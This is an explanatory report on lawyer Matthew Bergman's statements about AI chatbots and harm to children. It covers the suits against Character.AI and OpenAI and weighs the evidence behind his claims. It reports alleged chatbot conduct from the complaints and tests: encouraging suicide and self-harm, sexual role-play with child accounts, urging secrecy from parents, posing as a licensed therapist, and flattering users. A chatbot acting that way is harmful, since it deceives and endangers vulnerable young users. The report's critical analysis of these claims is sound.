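# Matthew Bergman's public statements on AI chatbots and harm to children

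## Who Matthew Bergman is and where he has spoken about chatbots

Matthew P. Bergman is an American product liability lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm that sues technology companies over harm to children and families. Since October 2024 he has represented families who blame AI chatbots for a relative's death or injury, in suits against Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bergman argues publicly that companies released chatbots before they were safe and tried them out on children. He expects lawsuits to change this sooner than self-regulation will.

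### Career and financial interest

Bergman (2026) summarized his career for a Senate committee in *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*. He first clerked for two federal appeals judges, one of whom, Diarmuid O'Scannlain, wrote *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a leading decision on when internet companies are immune from suit. He then joined a large national firm, where he defended companies facing environmental liabilities, before spending 25 years representing veterans and retired construction workers with lung cancer and other illnesses from toxic exposure. The Social Media Victims Law Center gives the figure as 30 years and identifies the defendants as asbestos companies. A biography that the Social Media Victims Law Center (2026) attached to a press release also lists a professorship at Lewis & Clark Law School and more than $1 billion recovered for clients.

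Bergman says he changed direction in the autumn of 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified to the same committee about harm to young users. He had also read *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision in which an appeals court let parents sue over the design of a Snapchat feature. He and his colleagues thought the decision offered a narrow way around the immunity that had defeated earlier suits, and he founded SMVLC that November. The firm says it now represents nearly 2,000 families. The chatbot suits listed below concern fifteen people.

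SMVLC works on contingency, so clients owe no fee unless their case brings in money. Bergman therefore stands to gain when courts accept the legal view he argues for in public, and his public appearances also help the firm find clients. The firm ends its press releases on the suits of September and November 2025 by offering families a free legal consultation, and a July 2025 episode of his podcast closes with an invitation for worried parents to visit the firm's website. He told the senators that he wanted reform so that "attorneys like me are no longer needed", and he may well mean it. Still, he speaks as an advocate for current and prospective clients, and his account of a case gives one side's version of it.

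### The legal terms

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries that their defective products cause. A design defect is a danger in the product's design, such as brakes too weak to stop any car of a given model, whereas a loose brake line on one car is a manufacturing fault. For chatbots, the argument is that the company chose dangerous features when it could have chosen safer ones. The features at issue in Bergman's suits include anthropomorphic design, which covers anything that makes a chatbot seem human, such as claimed feelings or a typing indicator. They also include sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The argument requires a court to treat software as a product, and a federal judge in Florida let the first chatbot suit go ahead on that basis in May 2025.

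Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) describes it as liability protection from third-party content. If a user posts something libelous on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. In the social media cases, Bergman tried to avoid this obstacle by suing over the platforms' design (endless scrolling, notifications and recommendation algorithms) rather than the posts.

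Chatbots change the problem because the company's own software writes the words. In *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*, an episode of the podcast CrisisTalk, Hepburn told Bergman that AI companies also invoke Section 230. Bergman said later in the interview that with a chatbot "there is no third party involved".

### The chatbot suits

Bergman's statements about chatbots mostly accompany a particular filing, so the dates help in reading them.

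- **October 2024:** *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida. SMVLC filed it with the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy organisation that has since shortened its name to Tech Justice Law.
- **9 December 2024:** *A.F. and A.R. v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Texas, again with the Tech Justice Law Project. Two families sued over harm to their children. One of them alleges that chatbots encouraged a boy to hurt himself and to turn on his parents, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI’s Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024).
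- **16 September 2025:** three more suits against Character.AI, two in Colorado and one in New York. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) filed them with the law firm McKool Smith for the family of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13, and for two surviving girls aged 13 and 15.
- **6 November 2025:** seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California state courts, with the Tech Justice Law Project. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) gave the ages of the four people who died as 17, 23, 26 and 48. The three survivors were 30, 32 and 48.
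- **11 June 2026:** a suit against OpenAI by Kristie Carrier over the suicide of her daughter Alice. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes her as a Canadian mother suing in California state court.
- **16 October 2026:** Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI, filed with SMVLC, over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. It announced two other suits the same day in which SMVLC has no part.

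Bergman usually speaks of children, and the Character.AI suits are all about minors. But Fortune (2025) counted six adults and one teenager among the seven people in the November filings against OpenAI, so only one of those cases is evidence about a child, though all seven may be good evidence about ChatGPT. On the day of the filings, Bergman said OpenAI had designed its model to entangle users "regardless of age, gender, or background".

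The families' claims about the chatbots' part in these deaths are allegations, which no court has yet found to be true. Character.AI and Google settled several of the cases in 2026, but the settlements did not determine fault. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets that an app company published.

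### The Garcia case

Bergman discusses *Garcia* more often than any other chatbot case. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking with a Character.AI chatbot named after the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reports the suit's claims that he grew isolated from his real life as the conversations became highly sexual, and that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts.

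Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleges that they knowingly marketed a dangerous product to children and deceived the public about it. Her complaint includes chat records in which, according to her lawyers, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed therapist and encouraged the boy's suicidal thinking. Their account appears in the Tech Justice Law Project press release *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*.

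Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation. On the day of the filing it announced new guardrails for children and suicide prevention resources. A Google spokesman told the ABA Journal that Google and Character.AI are separate and unrelated companies (*Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*).

### The kinds of statement and what each can show

Prepared press statements make up the largest part of Bergman's record on chatbots. He issued one with each group of suits listed above. Their wording is reliable because his firm or its co-counsel published it, and they show the position he wanted to take at the time. They are poor evidence of what happened to anyone. In the September 2025 release, for example, the firm's summary of the complaints uses "allegedly", but the sentence attributed to Bergman calls the same charge "a horrifying truth". The release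 on the Carrier suit quotes him referring to "a suicidal teenager" but doesn't give Alice Carrier's age, so readers need another source to establish whether hers was a child's case.

Reporters quote him more briefly and choose which sentences to use. The best-known example is in Payne's report on the Garcia suit for the Associated Press, where Bergman said "We believe" that if Sewell had not been on Character.AI, "he would be alive today". The quote shows that he holds a strong view about what caused Sewell's death, but it doesn't include his reasons. Anyone who repeats it without "We believe" presents a lawyer's belief as a finding.

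Bergman often appears on television with the families he represents. The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) lists a 2023 appearance with its clients on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and its *News Coverage* page links to an interview with him on Canada's CTV News. The CBS broadcast came before the first chatbot suit, and the CTV interview was about a jury verdict against Meta, so both belong to the social media campaign. Such appearances show how he presents a case to the public and which clients he puts forward. But when a parent describes a death and he gets a few edited sentences, he has little room to explain why he thinks a design feature caused it.

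He speaks at greater length in podcast interviews. Hepburn's, which seems to date from April 2026, is the most useful source for his reasoning about chatbots, because an outside interviewer pressed him and he qualified his views. He called chatbots that merely supply information less harmful than those that imitate human relationships. He also gave Character.AI credit for its changes, but added that it took a lawsuit to get them. Neither remark would probably have appeared in a press release. The transcript has errors, though. It spells the name in *Zeran v. America Online*, a well-known 1997 case, as both "Xeron" and "Zoran", so quotations whose meaning depends on a single word are best checked against the audio.

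Bergman's written Senate testimony of 18 March 2026 runs to 159 pages and sets out his full legal position, with cases and statutes, but it contains less about AI than its length suggests. The hearing concerned Section 230, the ten client cases he described were all against social media companies, and the parents he brought with him had lost children after social media use. He discusses chatbots mainly in a few pages near the end, where he argues that their output is not speech protected by the First Amendment and that, even if it were, sexual messages to minors would not be protected. He also spoke at the hearing, and IAPP's *Section 230 at 30* gives an independent summary. Tech Policy Press published a lightly edited transcript but asks readers to quote from the official audio.

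Bergman's statement in Britain on 15 June 2026 is also a press release, but it is about policy. The British government had announced a ban on social media for under-16s, and Bergman welcomed it and urged ministers to extend it to all AI chatbots. He evidently wants prohibitions as well as lawsuits. These releases can also be promotional. In this one, SMVLC says it was behind a successful trial against Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap, although its own timeline shows that Snap and TikTok settled before the trial began.

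### Whose words they are

Two other lawyers speak about the same cases, and their statements are easily mistaken for Bergman's. Laura Marquez-Garrett, who uses the pronoun they, is an attorney at SMVLC and works directly with the families. According to Briefly's *The Fight to Hold AI Companies Accountable for Children's Deaths*, a summary of a WIRED profile, Cedric Lacey found Marquez-Garrett, who helps run the firm with Bergman, after his 17-year-old son Amaurie died. Marquez-Garrett also spoke for the firm about the September 2025 suits in *An Alarming Threat to Kids*, an episode of the podcast Scrolling 2 Death.

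Meetali Jain directs Tech Justice Law and does not work for SMVLC. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) profiles her as the lawyer behind the first wrongful death cases against generative AI companies, while SMVLC says it filed the first such suit. Both descriptions are fair, since they filed *Garcia* together. Their joint press releases usually quote both of them, and some of the most memorable phrases are Jain's. She called Character.AI's platform "the predator" in 2024 and accused OpenAI in October 2026 of treating the public "like guinea pigs".

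Bergman used the phrase "intimacy economy" with Hepburn for a business that profits from users' emotional bonds with a chatbot. His co-counsel Jain had used it about a year earlier in an interview with Marketplace (2025). The two do not always use the same terms. Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, published the November 2025 complaints as *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), while Bergman told Hepburn that people use the term "AI psychosis" inaccurately.

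Statements are hardest to attribute in Social Media Victims Law Center's *When AI Hurts* (2025), a podcast episode of 9 July 2025 in which Bergman and Marquez-Garrett discuss Character.AI. The published transcript contains one long passage twice, with some of the speakers' names swapped. In the first version, Marquez-Garrett says the chatbots are explicitly designed to be sexualised and calls their behaviour sexual abuse. In the second, Bergman makes the point about design and introduces the one about abuse. A stray line just before the passage begins "Of course. Below is the transcript formatted with speaker labels", which reads like an AI tool's reply to a request to tidy the text. The transcript also gives Daenerys Targaryen's name as "Demetrius".

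Some lines appear under Bergman's name in both versions and can safely be attributed to him. In these, he says that adolescents have a particular need for approval, that they are learning to form relationships outside the family, and that time spent with an always-agreeable chatbot keeps them from acquiring those skills. The point that the brain changes faster in adolescence than at any time except infancy is attributed to him in one version and to Marquez-Garrett in the other, but he also made it to Hepburn. The speakers of the remaining disputed lines need to be checked against the recording. So do the speakers in the rest of the episode, where each remark appears only once and there is no second version to reveal a wrong label.

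## The claims that chatbots were tested on children and released before they were safe

Bergman claims that companies tested chatbots on children and released the products knowing they were unsafe. He also claims that the harm results from the chatbots' design and is not accidental. The three claims support one another, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Bergman's own words

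In an interview published on 9 December 2024, the day of the Texas filing, Bergman compared Google, in its dealings with Character.AI, to a drug company "doing experiments on third world populations" before selling to richer customers. The quotation appears in Futurism's *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*.

Blunter versions of this claim appear in court papers and parents' statements. In the Texas complaint, *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), Bergman's firm and its co-counsel allege that Google knew Character.AI's founders intended "to experiment on American kids". Megan Garcia told the ABA Journal that "they're experimenting on our kids". Another parent, Doe (2025), told senators, "Our children are not experiments."

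Bergman's claim that companies knew of the danger has widened. In the July 2025 podcast episode, he was talking about Character.AI, which he called "a product that's unsafe", according to the transcript. By 15 June 2026, he was describing AI chatbots in general as "platforms known to be unsafe for children".

Bergman made the point about design on television soon after Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats. He appeared with Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother who says a Character.AI chatbot drove her autistic son toward self-harm, and said, "This is what they're designed to do," according to Fox News' *Texas mom says AI chatbot drove autistic son toward self-harm, violent behavior*. In June 2026 he said that ChatGPT's responses to Alice Carrier "were not harmless glitches" but the predictable result of releasing the chatbot without safeguards. An earlier complaint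 by Adam Raine's family used similar wording, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

"Designed to do" could mean that the companies wanted children to come to harm, or that they wanted users to become attached and should have foreseen that some of them would be harmed. A design defect claim needs only the second, but one of the September 2025 complaints comes close to the first, alleging that programmers designed the product "in a manner that would abuse and molest children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The evidence below is mostly about what the companies could foresee.

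### Meena and the founding of Character.AI

The best support for Bergman's claim of premature release is Character.AI's origins. According to the Texas complaint, which draws here on press reports, Daniel De Freitas began building a chatbot at Google as early as 2017, and Google introduced it in 2020 as Meena. De Freitas wanted to release it to the public, but Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer then joined the project, which became LaMDA, and Google turned down their requests to release that too. The two men left in November 2021 to found Character.AI and opened it to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared.

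So the founders knew that their former employer had declined to release similar technology. Google's exact concerns are less clear. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers say Google thought Meena "too dangerous", but the Wall Street Journal passage in their own footnote says only that executives rebuffed the pair several times and, at least once, cited safety and fairness standards. Futurism reported in 2025 that the reasons were too little testing and unclear risks. Shazeer blamed "brand risk". In none of these accounts did Google find that the chatbot would harm a lonely teenager. It is also not settled that Google had refused to release the same technology that Character.AI used. The lawyers allege that Google employees first built Character.AI's underlying model, but only "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it without first-hand knowledge.

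Bergman also told Hepburn that researchers at Google Brain had warned about human-like chatbots in 2020 and lost their jobs. He seems to mean Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom the Texas complaint names. They warned in their paper that people readily attribute meaning and intention to machine-written text. Bergman considers this illusion dangerous, but they did not measure its effects on children.

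Shazeer's public remarks support the "experiment" charge more strongly. He said on the podcast No Priors in 2023 that the aim had always been to "let users decide what they think it's good for". He listed emotional support among the possible uses and added, "let's get it into users' hands, and see what happens". He also said in the interview that many people used the service because they were "lonely or troubled". He was speaking of users in general, but the service accepted anyone aged 13 or over, and the company used their conversations to train its models.

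Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology at Oxford, told Futurism that this open-ended release was the fundamental problem, because it is hard to make a product safe when nobody has settled what it is for. It is fair to call such a release an "experiment" in a loose sense, but Shazeer described neither a protocol nor anyone recording what happened to users, both of which a drug trial has.

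"Released before they were safe" also implies a standard that the company failed to meet. As of 2025, no federal law specific to AI required a safety test before release, and experts had not agreed on what such a test would contain. Doe asked Congress to require one, with certification by a neutral third party. Still, a company can check its product even if no law requires it. Futurism repeatedly asked Character.AI how it had determined that its platform was safe for minors but got no answer.

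### Google's alleged part

Besides describing Google's refusal to release Meena, Bergman told Futurism that the company "facilitated the creation of a shell company" to develop the technology away from legal and ethical scrutiny, then in effect bought it back through a licence. Garcia's complaint, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), calls Character.AI "the vehicle for the dangerous and untested technology" that Google would come to control. The Texas complaint describes an agreement in which the founders would cut their formal ties with Google for a time, build the product outside its safety rules and then hand over the results. Both complaints make these allegations on information and belief.

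The public record does show close dealings between Google and Character.AI after the founders left Google. In May 2023 Google announced that it would supply Character.AI with computing infrastructure, and one of the startup's engineers later said that without Google's chips it "wouldn't be a product". In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that licensed the startup's models and brought both founders back. Google helped Character.AI grow and gained from its work, but neither deal proves that the parties planned this in 2021.

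Google's description of the companies as unrelated is hard to reconcile with a $2.7 billion deal. The deal doesn't contradict Google's narrower claim that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. Futurism cites a report by The Information that Google threatened in 2023 to remove Character.AI from its app store over sexual content. If the report is right, Google knew about a serious problem, but it was also pressing for better filters, which would be odd if Character.AI were a shell company set up to avoid them.

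In April 2024, after Sewell Setzer's death and about four months before Google signed the licensing deal, scientists at Google DeepMind published a paper saying that human-like AI companions were dangerously understudied and that adolescents faced a heightened risk. They named suicide as a possible outcome, a warning that Harrison Dupré discusses alongside the lawsuits in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*. The paper is relevant to what Google knew when it signed the deal, but it can't show what anyone knew at the 2022 launch.

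A drug company experiments on one group in order to sell to another, so Bergman's comparison requires a second group, which here would be Google's own customers. His firm alleges, again on information and belief, that Character.AI's model would go into Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google said in December 2024 that it had not used the startup's technology in its products. Shazeer later helped lead work on Gemini, but that doesn't show what happened to the children's data. The settlement that Fortune (2026) reported in January came before any trial could test these allegations.

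### The charge against OpenAI

In the June 2026 release on the Carrier suit, Bergman said OpenAI had left out "fundamental safety measures in the rush to get ChatGPT 4.0 to market" ahead of its competitors. The release cites no internal document or testing record to support this, and it gets basic details wrong. The model was GPT-4o, and Alice Carrier, whom Bergman called a "suicidal teenager," was 24, according to Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*. Her case is therefore not evidence about children.

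OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the situation heartbreaking and said the company was reviewing the filing. He says in JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that OpenAI has since improved its responses with help from mental health experts. Those later improvements don't settle whether OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon.

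### Anthropomorphic design and the intimacy economy

Bergman told Hepburn that companies crossed a dangerous line when their chatbots began to mimic human relationships, mimicry he considers unnecessary. In the podcast transcript, he describes asking a Character.AI chatbot for a psychotherapist and getting a persona with an invented name, education and internship. When the user pointed to the notice that it was only a character, the chatbot said to ignore it. He also thinks the chatbots' sycophancy keeps adolescents from learning to deal with real people.

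Bergman uses the idea of an "intimacy economy" to explain why a company would want this. Social media firms sell advertising, so they profit from the time users spend looking at the screen. He argues that users who are more attached to a chatbot reveal more about what motivates their purchases, which gives the company better data and more ways to manipulate them.

His firm's filings give a somewhat different account of how Character.AI stood to profit. According to the Texas complaint, the company expected only $16.7 million in revenue in 2024, and its founders knew that subscriptions would never cover the cost of building their models. The value was in using conversations as training data. Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, the startup's main investor, wrote in 2023 of a "magical data feedback loop" between users and the model. Long, intimate chats would be valuable on either account, so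 the incentive Bergman describes is plausible, but his claim about purchases is less well supported.

His milder view of chatbots that only supply information limits this argument. He told Hepburn that they were unlikely to cause severe mental health harm, though he worried that they might make people intellectually lazy. Two months later he called for Britain to ban all AI chatbots for under-16s, which is hard to reconcile with that view. People use ChatGPT both for homework and as a confidant, so a rule for information-only products wouldn't clearly cover it. Information can also be dangerous. The Carrier family alleges that GPT-4o gave Alice advice on methods of suicide.

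### What chat logs can show about cause

Chat logs are the strongest evidence in these cases. The Texas complaint includes screenshots of a 17-year-old boy's conversations, which the plaintiffs say they did not edit. In one, a character said, apparently without prompting, that it had harmed itself in the past, and told the boy it loved him. The family says he began to hurt himself afterwards. In another, a chatbot responded to his parents' six-hour limit on screen time by expressing sympathy for children who kill their parents. If the screenshots are genuine, they show that the software produced messages no parent would accept from a human adult.

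The chat logs can't show what would have happened to the boy without the app. His family describes him as well-adjusted before he downloaded it in April 2023, and that order of events supports their account. But unhappy teenagers may also seek out chatbots, as Shazeer's remark about lonely users suggests, in which case distress would partly cause heavy use. Even precise counts from the logs can mislead. According to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's total could combine encouragement with referrals to a crisis line.

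Case reports are even weaker evidence of how common such harm is. Families come to Bergman's firm because something terrible has happened, and a teenager who felt better after talking to a chatbot has no reason to call a lawyer. The Texas complaint alleges serious harm to "thousands of kids", but it gives the histories of only two children, too few to support that number.

Broader research could help, but it was scarce when these suits began. Chatbot use is widespread. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) says that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI chatbot and that more than half use one several times a month. Michigan Public (2024) reported that some researchers feared companion chatbots would cut troubled young people off from family and friends. In 2025, Futurism said there was almost no comprehensive research on how human-like companions affect young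 people. Most of the concern rested on what researchers knew about adolescents and social media, which is a reason to study chatbots but doesn't show how chatbots affect them.

A court can reach a verdict without that research because it is deciding one person's case. In March 2026, a California jury found that social media addiction was a substantial factor in one young woman's depression, and it didn't need to know how many other users were depressed. Bergman could win a chatbot case in the same way, but he would still need broader evidence for his claims about children in general.

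### The ParentsTogether test

A test by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, which produced the research with help from another advocacy group, the Heat Initiative, comes closer to measuring how often chatbot conversations turn harmful. According to Mashable, adult specialists in online safety opened Character.AI accounts as minors and posed as minors in the chats. In 50 hours of conversation with 50 chatbots, they logged 669 harmful interactions, or roughly one every four and a half minutes. Chatbots playing adult characters simulated sexual acts with the child accounts and told them to hide the relationship from their parents.

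That is strong evidence that Character.AI's protections for minors were failing in 2025, since its filters let this much through to accounts registered to children. Bergman's co-counsel and Futurism's reporters had got similar results with their own accounts, so the finding does not depend on one group.

The rate is harder to interpret. The adults who typed the messages were looking for danger, whereas a real 13-year-old might spend the hour on a harmless adventure story. The groups that ran the test also decided what counted as harmful, and both campaign on the issue. A few of the 50 chatbots may have produced most of the harmful messages, which an average wouldn't show. Above all, the testers counted messages and no child took part, so the study can't show how many children such messages would injure.

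### The brakes comparison

According to the transcript of the July 2025 podcast, Bergman said that nobody would release a car if its brakes failed one time in ten, and that a product that "predictably leads to suicide, abuse, or emotional devastation" should not reach children either. Later in the episode, Marquez-Garrett put the figure for brakes at one in 1,000. Both numbers are illustrations, and neither lawyer gave a measured rate for chatbots.

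To calculate a failure rate, somebody would first have to define a failure. This is easy for brakes, which fail when the driver presses the pedal and the car doesn't stop. A chatbot failure might be a sexual message to a child, a reply that encourages suicide, or an actual injury, and these would give very different counts. The number of failures would then have to be divided by a total that fits the definition. For replies that encourage suicide, that would be the number of conversations in which a young user expressed suicidal thoughts. For injuries, it would be the number of young users, preferably with some record of how long each spent on the app.

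Character.AI has claimed more than 20 million monthly users but has repeatedly declined to tell journalists what share are minors. Bergman's firm has sued it over six young people, or about one for every three million users. That ratio is useless as a failure rate because most injuries never become lawsuits and most of the users may be adults. In the ParentsTogether test, a failure occurred every few minutes. These two figures aren't comparable to each other or to one in ten.

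An injury rate would also need a comparison group, such as similar teenagers who don't use chatbots, since some teenagers become suicidal without ever using one. A better test of Bergman's claim about design would compare two versions of the same chatbot, one with the human-like features and one without. His firm asserts in the Texas complaint that a much safer design is feasible at little or no extra cost. Neither the complaint nor the ParentsTogether test includes such a comparison of injuries.

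The analogy does hold on a narrower point. A manufacturer that learns its brakes sometimes fail can't wait for a perfect estimate before acting, especially when the repair is cheap. Bergman needs to prove only two things for that argument, that the company knew of a serious danger and that it had a practical way to reduce it.

### Should a chatbot shut off?

Bergman proposes that chatbots end conversations when a user talks about suicide or self-harm. He told Hepburn that apps do something similar when they lock a user out after two or three wrong passwords. He argues that a person in a "suicidal spiral" remains isolated as long as the conversation continues, even if some replies are supportive. The Carrier suit likewise faults ChatGPT for not ending Alice's conversations automatically or flagging her account for a human to step in.

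Hepburn, who edits a publication about crisis care and tests chatbots herself, said this point was still debated. AI companies used to stop the conversation and list resources. By spring 2026, she found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini kept talking while offering help, and ChatGPT had added links to call or text 988, the American crisis line. Character.AI still stopped the chat, but it relied on keywords. She said chatbots had great difficulty telling a figure of speech from real distress, particularly when someone hinted at suicide without naming it.

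Bergman replied, "if you can't get it right, don't do it at all". But a shut-off depends on the same detection, so the conversation he fears continues if the system misses the hint, and someone in no danger is cut off if it reacts to a figure of speech. His password comparison also leaves out the fact that a locked-out customer can reset the password, whereas a teenager who has just confided in a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else awake to talk to. Keeping the conversation open gives the chatbot more chances to steer the teenager to a crisis line, and may make them less likely to conceal their feelings next time.

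This case for staying open assumes the chatbot's replies are good. If a chatbot encourages suicide, as the families allege, every further message adds to the danger, and stopping is plainly better. Bergman and Hepburn cited no study comparing how users fare under the two approaches. A company could also combine them by ending the role-play or ordinary chat while keeping a crisis line on the screen and alerting a trained person.

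## Bergman's case for liability over self-regulation

Bergman's main argument for lawsuits is economic. He explained it most fully in the spring of 2026, in Children and Screens' podcast episode *Making Social Media Safer*. In his example, a car company can save $50 million a year by fitting bad brakes. If crash victims can sue, their claims will cost the company more than $50 million, so it will fit good brakes whether its managers are public-spirited or greedy. If the law makes it immune from such suits, it keeps the $50 million. Bergman calls this "simple Milton Friedman economics", after the free-market economist.

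Bergman told senators in March 2026 that families, clergy, police officers, doctors, psychologists and insurers now bear the cost of the injuries, according to the transcript in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew P. Bergman Gives Testimony on Section 230 Reform to Senate Committee*. Damages shift that cost to the company that chose the design, which then has a reason to compare the cost of an injury with the cost of preventing it.

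He has little faith in regulation or self-regulation. He told Children and Screens that regulators can only regulate what they know about, and that technology companies know a lot more than politicians. Self-regulation depends on conscience and fear of bad publicity. He says that years of hostile hearings, newspaper exposés and memos from worried employees made no difference at the social media companies. In his British statement of June 2026, he said change would come only from "real enforcement that hits their bottom line".

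Bergman (2023) argued in *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity* that American courts have dealt with a similar problem before. Under the 19th-century privity doctrine, people could generally sue over a dangerous product only if they had a contract with the defendant, which protected manufacturers that sold through dealers. Courts abandoned the doctrine in the early 20th century and later adopted strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defect even if it was careful. Bergman credits strict liability with making consumer goods much safer over the past 50 years. But governments were also writing safety rules for cars and other goods then, so this history doesn't show how much lawsuits contributed.

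The brakes example also assumes that the company will pay more in claims than it saves. Many injured people never sue, and some who sue lose. If only a tenth of the harm leads to damages, the company pays a tenth of the cost and still has reason to underspend on safety.

Immunity explains the behavior of social media companies better than that of chatbot companies. By mid-October 2025, no defendant had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). Character.AI therefore launched in 2022 without clear immunity, despite the prospect of lawsuits. Bergman could reply that nobody had yet brought such a case, so the company had little reason to budget for one.

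### The asbestos comparison

In December 2024 Bergman, who had spent decades suing over asbestos, told Futurism that Character.AI's conduct was like putting "raw asbestos" into a building's ventilation. He also compared it to contaminating drinking water with dioxin.

A polluting factory saves money on waste disposal while its neighbours fall ill, which is the textbook example of a business leaving its costs to others. If the families' allegations are true, Character.AI saved money and kept users by not checking ages strictly, while parents paid for treatment and funerals. Comparing the company to a polluter also implies that it knew of the danger. Its founders knew that Google had declined to release similar technology, but that is much less than knowing that a product kills people.

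The comparison with asbestos is weakest on causation. Bergman told Futurism that "the outcomes speak for themselves", but this is truer of asbestos than of chatbots. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, is rare among people who were never exposed to it. Suicide has many causes and was common among teenagers before chatbots existed, so a death alone is weak evidence against the product. James Gatto, a lawyer who advises on AI at the firm Sheppard Mullin, told the ABA Journal that each case could turn out differently, depending on whether there was "a user issue" and what safeguards the company had.

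Asbestos in a vent is also the same hazard for everyone in the building, and nobody wants it there, whereas a chatbot produces different words for each user, and many users value them. Because the law gives words protections that asbestos doesn't have, a court can't simply order a company to remove the harmful ones. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, calls harm from conversations a novel situation for familiar tort doctrines.

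### Character.AI's ban on minors

Bergman's best evidence that lawsuits work is Character.AI's announcement on 29 October 2025 that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bergman called it "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

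Bergman later gave his own side more credit for the ban. In the spring he told Hepburn that "it took a lawsuit to get them there", and in June the Social Media Victims Law Center statement said the firm had "forced the platform to stop providing chatbot service to minors". The later claim is compatible with his praise, since a company can act responsibly under pressure. But "forced" is misleading if readers take it to mean a court order, because no judge imposed the ban. Character.AI announced it more than two months before the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

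Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, described the same decision as self-regulation and compared it to the age ratings that the film and video game industries set for themselves. But she also told Bloomberg Government that other companies might follow because of government probes and the public outcry that the litigation had generated. She and Bergman agree that lawsuits contributed to the pressure, and disagree mainly about whether to call the result voluntary.

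Meetali Jain, Bergman's co-counsel, called the ban a "good first step" but said it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. That is a problem for the cost-shifting argument, because a company can reduce its expected damages by making a product safer or, as Character.AI did, by turning away the customers whose injuries are most likely to bring lawsuits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Megan Garcia questioned how the company would verify ages, and that the families' lawyers worried about cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on the chatbots.

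The ban also followed government action and a year of press reports on Character.AI's failures. In the summer of 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general warned technology companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming minors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September, the same month Bergman filed three new suits. California's governor signed a chatbot safety law in mid-October, and senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors in the same week as Character.AI's announcement.

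A before-and-after comparison can show that the ban was feasible and that Character.AI adopted it only after heavy outside pressure. That counts against the idea that companies would have done it unprompted. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effects of the FTC, the press or the new laws, some of which were responses to the lawsuits. Records of what Character.AI's directors discussed that autumn would be better evidence, but the cases settled without a trial that might have made those records public.

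Comparing companies supports Bergman's case a little. Bloomberg Government counted six family suits by mid-October 2025, five of them against Character.AI, and Bergman told Hepburn that nobody else in the industry had taken accountability in the same way. But OpenAI has since faced many more suits without excluding teenagers. In October 2026 state attorneys general were still objecting to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Character.AI's ban may have been easier for a small company whose main product was already in trouble, and no one has published figures showing that fewer young people were harmed after it.

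### What the Garcia ruling decided

The ban came five months after Judge Anne Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, the only substantive ruling in these cases by late October 2026. In her order of 20 May 2025, she ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether the law would allow the claims, so Conway did not decide whether a chatbot contributed to Sewell Setzer's death.

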